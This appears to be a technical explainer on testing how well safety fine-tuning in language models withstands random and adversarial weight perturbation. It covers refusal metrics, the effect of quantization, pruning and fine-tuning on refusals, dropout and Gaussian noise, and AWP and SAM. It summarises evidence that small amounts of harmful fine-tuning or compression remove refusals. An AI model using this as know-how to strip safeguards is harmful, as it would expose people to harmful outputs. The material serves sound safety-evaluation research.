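# Testing the robustness of safety fine-tuning with random and adversarial weight perturbation

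## Safety fine-tuning, tampering and what a weight test would have to show

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a pretrained language model to refuse harmful requests. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and anyone with a copy of the weights can adjust them again. Weight perturbation tests how robust the refusals are. A tester changes the weights slightly, either at random or in the direction that does the most damage, and counts how many harmful requests the model still refuses. Both methods come from research on generalisation, which is how well a network performs on data it has not seen. Researchers in that field used dropout and Gaussian noise for random changes, and adversarial weight perturbation for worst-case ones, to train more robust networks. Using these methods to predict whether refusals will survive real changes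 to a model, some of them hostile, is newer and less certain.

### Training and refusal

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To train it, developers need a loss: a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text they want. For a prompt x and a desired answer y, the usual loss is

L(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ)

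where θ stands for all the weights together. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step.

Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text and leaves a model that will continue almost any document, including harmful ones. Safety fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the common techniques, which include training on sample instructions with good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer. Developers call the result an aligned model. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign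 Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which replies that it can't fulfil the request when asked how to rob a bank. That reply comes from the same weights as everything else the model writes, not from a separate filter, so a change to the weights can make it disappear.

### How researchers score refusals

The commonest measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test prompts that a model fails to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) writes it as an average over a set H of harmful prompts:

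ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ 1[the judge labels the answer unsafe]

The bracket equals 1 if an answer is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The resulting number depends heavily on who or what judges the answers.

Keyword matching is the crudest method. A program searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Peng and colleagues chose it because it was the fastest option, and their results show that it can err in both directions. A pretrained Llama-2 model with no safety training looked safer than it was because it repeated its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's request), and the program counted the wording as a refusal. A Llama-2 chat model with heavily perturbed weights produced strings of disconnected words, which passed for compliance because they contained no refusal phrase. The second error is a risk in any test that perturbs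 weights, since a large enough change will wreck any model's language.

The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and labels the answer. Cao and colleagues used two judges with four labels: refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text. For most of the models tested, the two judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer complied. Agreement was lower in Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), where a second judge relabeled 11,470 answers, some of them from tests of truthfulness and bias, and matched the first on 89.9%.

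Two judges can agree and both be wrong. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers, using the median of five raters on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching overstated the harm by 0.484 on average, and its ranking of the study's 17 attack methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (rank correlation −0.39). An older judge prompt for GPT-4 overstated the harm by 0.208. Much of the excess came from answers that neither refused nor helped. In one earlier experiment, translating requests into Scots Gaelic had apparently defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

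Their remedy, the StrongREJECT score, combines willingness with usefulness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1. A judge model rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and a program rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1. A non-refusing answer rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5, whereas the ASR would count it as a complete success. An ASR of 50% is therefore not equivalent to a StrongREJECT score of 0.5, and neither measure can be converted into the other. With the StrongREJECT rubric, the average error against the human raters fell to 0.012.

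### Kinds of tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while answering) in a way that weakens its safeguards, whether or not anyone intended that. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, distinguish it from prompt attacks, which leave the model unchanged. Tamper resistance is the extent to which a model keeps refusing harmful requests after tampering that leaves it capable. Capability matters here because an incoherent model is of little use to an attacker. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, count only attacks that lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by at most a tenth.

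Compressing a model changes its weights without any attempt to teach it anything. Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, which saves memory. Pruning sets weights that seem unimportant to zero. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of small model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used one of two four-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Another four-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted the judged refusal rate by less than three points, so the number of bits alone does not determine the effect on refusals. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that pruning 10% or 20% of the weights also badly destabilised refusals, without any retraining. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression sometimes strengthens a model's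 tendency to refuse.

Benign fine-tuning, which trains a model on ordinary task data with no intent to weaken safety, often weakens it anyway. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight aligned models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of these, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the LoRA runs that weakened the model's refusals, compliance rose to between 34% and 59%. Training all the weights raised it to between 54% and 84%.

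The effect on refusals depended heavily on the training data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in every LoRA run on seven models, while GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did so in only one of the seven. Repeating a run with a different random seed also changed harmful compliance, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

Harmful fine-tuning trains a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Peng and colleagues found that training on just ten examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.2% to 85.2%. Targeted edits change the weights or internal directions that refusals depend on and leave the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

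### Open weights and the appeal of a cheap test

This matters mainly because many developers release their models' weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, had weights that anyone could download.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw a bad release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers lose these controls when they release the weights. Users can switch off an external filter, nobody monitors use centrally, and copies stay in circulation after the developer stops offering the model. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.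 Developers of closed models face a milder form of the problem if they sell fine-tuning as a service or if someone steals the weights.

The obvious way to measure tamper resistance is to tamper with the model, but doing this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuning attacks differ in their data, length and training algorithm, and a model that withstands one may fail against another. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive". Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, or 360 trials per model across nine attacks. Few developers report such tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which the developer had published results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

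A perturbation test avoids most of this work. Peng and colleagues move the weights along three random directions, try 20 settings along each, and test every altered model on 80 harmful prompts, which takes 4,800 answers and no training. The tester needs harmful prompts but no harmful answers to train on, and doesn't have to guess what data or method an attacker would choose. Searching for the worst nearby weights takes more compute because it requires gradients. It still doesn't require examples of compliance, because the tester can define the loss on the model's own refusals and look for the change that makes them least likely. The random version has already given one encouraging result, a "safety basin" around aligned models within which random changes leave refusals intact.

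Che and colleagues make a more general argument for such stress tests by analogy with engineering. Engineers test critical systems under loads at least as great as those they expect in service, and design buildings to bear several times their intended load. The analogy works as long as the test load resembles the real one. Loading a floor with sandbags helps predict whether it will hold a crowd because both press downwards. But a model's weights can change in billions of independent directions, and the effect of a large change in one direction may not predict the effect of a small change in another.

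### Three claims a test might support

The most modest claim is that a model still refuses after small accidental changes to its weights, such as rounding. Random noise is a natural but imperfect stand-in for these changes. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, so the error is less evenly spread than noise drawn from a single distribution. For the test to support the claim, noise of about the same size as the rounding error would have to remove about as many refusals as rounding does.

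The claim that refusals survive benign fine-tuning is stronger, because gradient descent picks the direction of the weight change, even if nobody is targeting refusals. A perturbation test gives each model one score, but the same model may lose almost no refusals after training on school mathematics and a great many after training on general instructions. The score does not reflect which data the next user will train on. At best, it could rank models by their fragility when all of them receive the same training. That ranking would have to hold across many models, and the differences between models would have to be distinguishable from differences between seeds, which can reach 26 points.

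The hardest claim to support is that refusals survive deliberate attempts to remove them, because an attacker can choose the direction in which to change the weights, check the result and try again. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so models can differ only in how much data, computing power and skill the removal takes. A useful perturbation score would have to be higher for models whose safeguards are harder to remove, and this would have to hold for attacks that the score's designers had not tried.

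If refusals survived every weight change of a given size that leaves the model capable, they would also survive random noise and benign fine-tuning within that size. Surviving random noise doesn't guarantee that they would survive benign fine-tuning or every such change. Failing a noise test is more informative than passing one, because if random noise removes the refusals from a model that still works, an attacker can remove them by adding noise.

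## Dropout and Gaussian noise as random changes to the weights

The result of a noise test on a model depends partly on how the noise is drawn. Dropout switches off whole units of a network at random, while Gaussian noise adds a small random number to every weight. Both make changes without regard to their effect on the model, but they distribute those changes very differently, and a number that measures the size of one method's changes often has a different meaning for the other.

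### How dropout works

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers h, the activations of the units in the previous layer, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W:

z = W h

A simple non-linear function then turns z into the activations of the next layer. Row i of W holds the weights used to compute output i, and column j holds the weights through which unit j influences the next layer.

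A large network trained on little data tends to overfit, which means it fits chance patterns in the training examples and does worse on new ones. To reduce this, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) proposed leaving out a random half of the units on each training example. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) described the method in full and tested it on images, speech, text and genetic data.

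For each training example, the program draws a new mask m, a list with one entry per unit. Each entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies each unit's activation by its entry, so a unit whose entry is 0 outputs 0. It then computes the loss and the gradient on this thinned network. Srivastava and colleagues usually kept hidden units with probability 0.5 and inputs with probability 0.8.

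If half of a layer's units are switched off during training and all of them are switched on afterwards, the next layer receives inputs about twice as large as those it was trained on. The original remedy was to multiply each unit's outgoing weights after training by p, the probability that a unit is kept. An equivalent method divides the surviving activations by p during training and leaves the weights unchanged afterwards. With this method, each activation h_j is multiplied during training by a random number r_j, which equals 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1. No mask is applied at test time, so every unit is on and the network is no longer random.

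### Masking single weights, and multiplying by Gaussian noise

DropConnect applies the mask to individual weights. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, replaced W h with

z = (M ∘ W) h

where M is a matrix of random zeros and ones and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. Each unit thus receives input from its own random selection of units in the previous layer. The masks had to differ from example to example. When Wan and colleagues used one mask for a whole batch of 128 examples, it did too little to prevent overfitting.

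Dropout can work without switching units fully off. Srivastava and colleagues also tried multiplying each activation by a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and variance σ². Setting σ² = (1 − p)/p gives this noise the same mean and variance as ordinary dropout, so σ = 1 when p = 0.5. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the Gaussian version had a test error of 0.95%, against 1.08% for ordinary dropout. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the errors were 12.5% and 12.6%, respectively.

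Shen, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Dropout*, named this family and added a version that draws the multiplier uniformly between 0 and 1. According to their analysis, more variable noise produces more varied subnetworks, but it also makes a layer's outputs fluctuate together, which works against the independence dropout is supposed to encourage. In their experiments, Gaussian noise with mean 0.5 and a variance between 1/5 and 1/3 gave the best balance between these effects.

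### Why dropout is a kind of weight noise

Dropout acts on activations, but a change to the weights can produce exactly the same result. Let D be a matrix with the multipliers r_1, r_2, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

W (D h) = (W D) h

Multiplying activation j by r_j has the same effect as multiplying column j of the next weight matrix by r_j. Dropping unit j is therefore the same as setting that column to zero.

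Take a layer with activations h = (1, 2) and weights

W = [3 1; 0 −2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The output is (5, −4). Switching off the second unit changes h to (1, 0), and the output becomes (3, 0). Keeping h as it was and clearing the second column of W gives (3, 0) as well. With p = 0.5, rescaling doubles both results to (6, 0).

Wan and colleagues show the same correspondence with a picture of the weight mask. Dropout on the previous layer's outputs removes whole columns of the weight matrix, and dropout on the current layer's outputs removes whole rows. The match for rows is exact if the non-linear function maps 0 to 0, as most common ones do. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) derives the Gaussian version, which it calls correlated weight noise, in which a single random scale multiplies all the weights leaving a unit.

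The weight change itself is W(D − I), where I is the identity matrix. Large weights move a lot, small ones move a little, and a weight of zero doesn't move at all. The effect on the output also depends on the activations. For output i, the variance that dropout adds is

Var(z_i) = ((1 − p)/p) Σ_j W_ij² h_j²

Dropping a unit changes the outputs more when the unit is strongly active and has large outgoing weights, and not at all when it is silent. Each dropped unit affects all the outputs, so their changes are correlated. DropConnect with the same rescaling adds the same variance to each output, but it draws a separate mask for every weight, so the outputs change independently.

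Additive Gaussian noise replaces W with W + E, where each entry of E is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The added variance is then

Var(z_i) = σ² Σ_j h_j²

The weights no longer appear in the formula, so every output receives the same amount of noise whether its weights are large or small. This noise is isotropic, meaning it is equally likely to point in any direction in weight space. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* and describe the noise from continuous dropout as anisotropic, or uneven across directions.

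Dropout also draws a new mask for every training example, whereas a weight perturbation test draws the noise once and runs every prompt on the same altered model. To use dropout as a stand-in for a permanent change to the weights, a tester would have to keep the same mask for all the prompts. Otherwise each answer would come from a slightly different model, and the refusal rate would be an average over those models.

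### What dropout did for generalisation

Dropout reduced test error on every data set that Srivastava and colleagues tried. On photographs of house numbers, error fell from 3.95% for the best convolutional network without dropout to 2.55% with dropout in all layers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, it fell from 43.48% to 37.20%. A six-layer speech recogniser's error fell from 23.4% to 21.8%. The improvement was smaller for sorting Reuters news articles by topic, where error fell from 31.05% to 29.62%, possibly because that data set was large enough that overfitting was a minor problem. Training with dropout took two or three times as long.

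Wan and colleagues trained the same two-layer network, with 800 units per layer, on MNIST without noise, with dropout and with DropConnect. With rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for any negative input, the error was 1.62% without noise, 1.28% with dropout and 1.20% with DropConnect. With sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the error was 1.38% with dropout and 1.55% with DropConnect. Both kinds of noise reduced the error, but neither was consistently better than the other.

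One explanation of dropout is that it averages many networks with little computation. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, so dropout trains a very large family of thinned networks that share their weights, and the full network used at test time approximates their average. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on MNIST by sampling thinned networks for each test image and averaging their predictions. They needed about 50 samples to match the full network, and further samples helped only slightly. Wan and colleagues objected that this approximation has no mathematical justification, because it averages a unit's inputs rather than its outputs. If the input to a ReLU varies around 0 with standard deviation 1, the unit's output averages about 0.4, but the approximation gives 0. They therefore drew random samples at test time.

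The 2012 paper's title refers to its explanation for why dropout helps, which is that it prevents co-adaptation. During ordinary training, a unit can learn to correct the mistakes of particular other units, and such arrangements often fail on new data. Dropout removes units at random, which pushes each unit towards being useful in many combinations. As evidence, Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks of 256 hidden units to reproduce images of digits, one with dropout and one without. Single units in the network trained without dropout seemed to detect nothing recognisable, while many of those trained with dropout picked out edges, strokes and spots. This fits the explanation, but it rests on looking at pictures of the units, and the two networks reproduced new images about equally well.

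The third explanation is a mathematical result for simple models. Suppose that a single linear unit has weights w_j, inputs h_j, output z and target t. Averaged over the dropout noise, its squared error is

½(t − z)² + ½ ((1 − p)/p) Σ_j w_j² h_j²

The first term is the error without noise. The second is half the variance that the noise adds to the output, and it acts as a penalty on large weights attached to strongly active inputs. Unlike standard weight decay, this penalty depends on the data. Srivastava and colleagues derive it for linear regression, and Shen and colleagues obtain the same form for Gaussian noise. Deep networks have no such exact formula, but the result still gives reason to expect that a network trained with dropout will tolerate the random loss of its own units. It gives no reason to expect the network to tolerate changes chosen for the damage they do.

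### Dropout in current language models

The benefit of dropout depends on the amount of training data. When Srivastava and colleagues varied the number of digit images in the training set, dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 examples. With more data, the gain grew and then shrank as overfitting lessened.

Language models usually have little to gain from dropout. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that developers have so much text that even the largest models typically see each piece of it no more than once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that dropout makes models worse under these conditions. Models pretrained without it were better at predicting text, handling grammar and, after fine-tuning, answering questions about a passage. Using dropout only early in training didn't reverse the result.

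The same study found that, at large enough scale, models trained without dropout were easier to edit with MEND, a method for changing individual facts in a model. Its proposed explanation is that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact. This is in some tension with Srivastava and colleagues' 2014 argument that making many copies of each unit would be a poor way for a network to cope with dropout. The editing experiments dealt with facts, but if the copying hypothesis is right and extends to refusals, an attacker would have to disable every copy.

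Many popular models, including Meta's LLaMA family, have no dropout layers, so applying dropout at test time removes units from a network that was not trained with units missing. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* while looking for ways to detect confident wrong answers. They used 1,221 questions from CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and sampled ten answers to each. Randomly dropping 1% of the outputs of the higher MLP layers, which process each token's activations separately, lowered accuracy from 70.11% to 67.50%. With small additive noise instead of dropout, accuracy was 70.83%.

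The fall amounts to about 32 questions. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for these accuracies, but a score near 70% on 1,221 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that suggests, because every test used the same questions. The fall is still only modest evidence of harm, and the slight rise with additive noise is not evidence of a benefit.

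The model had not been trained with additive noise either, as Liu and colleagues point out, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason for the difference. They suggest that additive noise shifts an activation but leaves its information in place, while dropout erases it. Dropout may also have been the larger change, since the experiment did not match the two kinds of noise for size. Setting a random 1% of a matrix's rows to zero removes, on average, 1% of the sum of its squared entries, so the change has a norm of about √0.01, or 10%, of the matrix's norm. Even a 1% dropout rate is therefore a substantial change to the weights in the layers concerned.

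The additive noise in this study was also uniform rather than Gaussian, and it was applied to the activations rather than the weights. Liu and colleagues argue that noise on the weights would have a similar effect, but their derivation adds the same random number to every weight feeding an output. If each weight had its own independent draw, the contributions would partly cancel. The 70.83% figure is therefore only indirect evidence of how Gaussian weight noise affects a model.

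Dropout is a poor probe of refusals for the same reasons. If a model stopped refusing under test-time dropout, the tester would need to find out whether the safety training was fragile or the whole model had been disrupted. Gaussian noise doesn't remove that problem, but a tester can make the noise as small as necessary and apply it the same way to every model.

### The size of Gaussian noise

The usual measure of a weight change is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a model has d weights and each receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the squared changes average σ² and add up to about dσ². The norm is then

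‖ε‖ ≈ σ √d

For 7 billion weights, √d is about 83,666, so noise with σ = 0.003 has a norm of 0.003 × 83,666 ≈ 251. Chen and colleagues give 250.99 for this level of noise in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

With this many weights, the norm of the noise hardly varies from draw to draw. Its standard deviation is about σ/√2, or 0.002, so practically every random perturbation at this setting lands 251 units from the original weights. Yet the noise moves a typical weight by only about 0.003, and it moves the model by about the same amount along any single direction fixed in advance. If refusals depended mainly on one such direction, random noise could move the model far from its original weights while barely testing that direction.

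For a given σ, the norm of the noise also grows with the size of the model. Noise with σ = 0.003 has a norm of about 794 in a model with 70 billion weights, and a tester would have to reduce σ to about 0.00095 to keep the norm at 251. Testing small and large models with the same σ is therefore different from testing them with the same norm, and the two tests could rank the models differently.

### Scaling the noise to each layer

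Using the same σ for the whole model perturbs some layers more than others relative to the size of their weights. For example, suppose two matrices from different layers have 16 million weights each, one with a norm of 100 and the other with a norm of 20. Noise with σ = 0.003 has a norm of 0.003 × 4,000 = 12 in both. That is 12% of the first matrix's norm but 60% of the second's, so the second layer may well account for most of the damage.

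Noise of a fixed size can give different scores to models that behave identically. Suppose a network has two consecutive weight matrices with ReLU units between them. Multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But the noise is now ten times smaller relative to the first matrix and ten times larger relative to the second, so the test result would change.

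Scaling the noise to each layer avoids this. For a layer with weights W_l, the tester draws a matrix G_l of Gaussian noise and rescales it:

E_l = ρ ‖W_l‖ G_l / ‖G_l‖

ρ sets the size of the change as a fraction of the layer's norm. With ρ = 0.1, the noise has a norm of 10 for a matrix with a norm of 100, and a norm of 2 for a matrix with a norm of 20. When one matrix in the ReLU example is scaled up and the other down, their noise scales with them, so the score stays the same. Across the model, the total noise has a norm of ρ times the norm of all the scaled weights together.

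Layers can differ in their sensitivity to the same relative noise. When Liu and colleagues tuned their activation noise for detecting wrong answers, the best level was 0.05 in the upper layers but 0.01 in the middle and lower ones. They say the lower layers tolerate less noise because errors there spread through the rest of the network. Scaling noise by layer also uses the same noise scale for every weight in a layer, whereas dropout makes bigger changes to columns with bigger weights.

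The formulas let us express the different kinds of noise in one unit, the typical size of the change relative to the norm of the weight matrix. In the table, n is the number of weights in the matrix, and dropout and DropConnect both include the rescaling by 1/p.

| Noise | Change to the weight matrix W | Typical size relative to ‖W‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | multiplies each column by 0 or 1/p | √((1 − p)/p) |
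| DropConnect | multiplies each weight by 0 or 1/p | √((1 − p)/p) |
| Continuous dropout (mean 1) | multiplies each column by a Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ | σ |
| Additive Gaussian noise | adds a Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ to each weight | σ√n / ‖W‖ |
| Layer-scaled Gaussian noise | adds a random matrix of norm ρ‖W‖ | ρ |

The symbol σ is a fraction in continuous dropout, but in additive noise it has the same units as the weights. Chen and colleagues used both methods in one set of training experiments, with σ = 0.4 for continuous dropout and σ = 0.01 for additive noise. The first value means a change of about 40% of a layer's norm. The effect of the second depends on the size of the weights. If their root mean square were 0.02, the change would be 50%, which is larger than the change from dropout despite the smaller σ. Liu and colleagues' figures are on a third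 scale, since they are upper limits on a uniform shift in the activations.

The noise level can be unclear even within a single study. Chen and colleagues give σ = 0.003 in their main text for a safety result on Qwen2.5-7B, but their appendix gives σ = 0.03 for what appears to be the same result. These levels correspond to noise norms of 251 and 2,510. Comparing noise tests across studies therefore requires knowing the noise level and how it was scaled. If the noise was unscaled, it also requires knowing the number of weights and the norm of each layer.

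## Adversarial weight perturbation and the search for the worst nearby weights

Random noise produces a typical weight change of a given size. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) uses gradients to search for the most damaging change within the same size limit. It began as a way to train better image classifiers by keeping the loss low across a whole neighbourhood of weights. The arguments about what low loss across a neighbourhood predicts apply to any perturbation test.

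### Adversarial weight perturbation

AWP came out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that still make a network misclassify them. The standard defence is adversarial training. During training, a program searches for such changes and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. The loss is

L_adv(θ) = (1/m) Σ max ℓ(x_i + δ_i, y_i; θ)

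where m is the number of images, ℓ is the loss on one image x_i with label y_i, and the maximum runs over all changes δ_i within a fixed limit.

Networks trained this way overfit badly. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained an 18-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. By the end it withstood attack on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. Its test robustness had peaked at epoch 103. Up to then, random changes to the weights hardly affected the loss, but afterwards the loss became steadily more sensitive to them. This suggested training the network on the worst nearby weights as well as the worst nearby images:

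min_θ max_v L_adv(θ + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ ρ‖W_l‖ in every layer l

This is a min-max problem. The inner search finds the weight change v that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts θ to lower that loss. The limit ρ is a fraction of each layer's norm, as in layer-scaled noise and for the same reasons.

One training step runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of images and alters each one in ten small gradient steps that raise the loss.
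2. It holds the altered images fixed, computes the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights uphill. If the change in a layer exceeds the limit, the program shrinks it to fit.
3. It computes the gradient again at the perturbed weights θ + v.
4. It subtracts v to restore the original weights, then takes an ordinary downhill step with the gradient from step 3.

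The net effect is

θ ← θ − η ∇L_adv(θ + v)

The perturbed weights are used only to compute the gradient. Without the restoring step, each round of training would also move the weights uphill by v. Wu and colleagues found that a single uphill step on the weights worked about as well as five or ten. The single step added roughly 8% to the training time, since the attack on the images already required ten gradient computations.

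The program can tailor an image change to one image, but all the images in a batch share the same weight change v, so v has to raise the average loss over the batch. Tampering with weights is similar, because the model uses the same altered weights for every prompt.

On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 8/255 of the full range, AWP raised accuracy on attacked test images from 52.79% to 55.39% at the best epoch. The gain was much larger at the last epoch, from 44.44% to 54.73%. However, AWP lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.57% to 82.00% at the best epoch. In a larger network, it raised accuracy against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, from 52.60% to 54.04%, so the gain isn't limited to weaker attacks.

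The difference between the two epochs suggests that AWP mostly prevents late overfitting. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. In its experiments, small weight perturbations during training slightly improved the best robustness to attacked images, but large ones reduced it considerably. The paper's proposed explanation is that a network has limited capacity, and resisting large weight changes leaves less of it for resisting attacks on inputs. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' results at ρ = 0.02, where the loss surface was the flattest they obtained but robustness fell on both training and test images. Tolerance of weight changes is therefore distinct from tolerance of attacked inputs, and training can improve one while reducing the other.

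### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, applied nearly the same idea to ordinary training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) solves

min_θ max_ε L(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ r

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here L is the usual training loss on unaltered data, and r is the perturbation radius, a Euclidean distance for the whole network. The program approximates the worst point with one step along the gradient, scaled to length r:

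ε̂ = r ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

It then measures the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ε̂)

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, call adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) "almost identical" but note that they serve different purposes. AWP raises the loss on attacked images to make the network robust to attack, while SAM raises the ordinary loss to make the network generalise better. AWP also limits the perturbation of each layer in proportion to the norm of that layer's weights. SAM sets one radius for all the weights together, so most of the perturbation can go to whichever layer has the steepest gradient.

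SAM needs two gradient computations per step, so Foret and colleagues let the networks without SAM train for twice as many epochs if that helped them. SAM still did better in nearly every comparison. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the test error of one wide network from 2.2% to 1.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it reduced the lowest error of a 152-layer network from 20.3% to 18.4%. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were randomly changed, SAM raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 68.8% to 93.4%. Researchers have since built safety training on both SAM and AWP.

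### What one gradient step misses

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the current weights. The worst weights within a very short distance lie in that direction, but the worst weights within a longer distance may not, because the slope changes along the way. This problem is greatest near a minimum, where the gradient is almost zero and the rise in loss depends on the curvature.

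Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and the loss is 50a² + ½b². The curvature is 100 along a and 1 along b. At a = 0 and b = 0.01, the gradient points entirely along b. A step of length 1 along b raises the loss by about 0.51, while a step of the same length along a raises it by 50. A search that takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each will turn towards a once it has moved even slightly off the b axis.

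Foret and colleagues saw this effect in real networks. They trained networks with one, two, three or five uphill steps per update and recorded the estimated sharpness, which is the largest rise in loss the search found within the radius. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.17 with one step and 2.26 with five. These figures come from different networks, so the gap may not come from the search alone. But training against a stronger search should, if anything, make a network flatter, so the single step probably missed most of the rise.

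The networks' test error was 2.77% in both cases, so a crude search was good enough for training. In a safety test, a crude search would be a serious flaw, because any rise it misses makes the model look more robust than it is. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used a search that sets its own step sizes and found that 20 steps were typically enough for the result to settle.

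### Average and worst case at a minimum

For small changes to the weights, the loss is approximately

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + ε·∇L(θ) + ½ εᵀHε

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. For a model with n weights, H has n perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. Each has a curvature λ_i, its eigenvalue. At a minimum the gradient is zero and none of the curvatures is negative. If a step goes a distance c_i along direction i, the loss rises by

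½ Σ λ_i c_i²

and a step of length r has Σ c_i² = r².

A random step favours no direction, so each c_i² averages r²/n. The average rise is therefore

r² · trace(H) / (2n)

where trace(H) is the sum of all the curvatures. The worst step puts its whole length into the direction with the largest curvature, λmax, and raises the loss by

r² · λmax / 2

Dividing the second expression by the first gives λmax divided by the mean curvature. The two tests agree when the loss curves equally in every direction, but can differ by a factor approaching n when a few directions have nearly all the curvature.

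For example, if a model has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and zero in all the others, the trace is 1,000. At a radius of r = 1, a random step raises the loss by 1,000/2,000,000 = 0.0005 on average, and the worst step raises it by 50, which is 100,000 times as much. Even the most harmful of a million independent random steps would typically raise the loss by only about 0.002. For random noise to raise the loss by 50 on average, the tester would have to increase the radius to about 316.

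For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, r² is about σ²n, so n cancels and the average rise in loss is σ² · trace(H)/2. A larger model with the same trace therefore has the same average rise at the same σ, even though the noise moves its weights further.

Image classifiers are also more sensitive to adversarial weight changes than to random ones. When Wu and colleagues perturbed a trained network, random changes clearly raised its loss on attacked images only at ρ = 1, where the change is as large as the weights. Adversarial changes raised it far more at ρ = 0.005. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measured flatness in random and adversarial directions, and also found that the loss rose quickly in adversarial directions at a relative size of 0.005.

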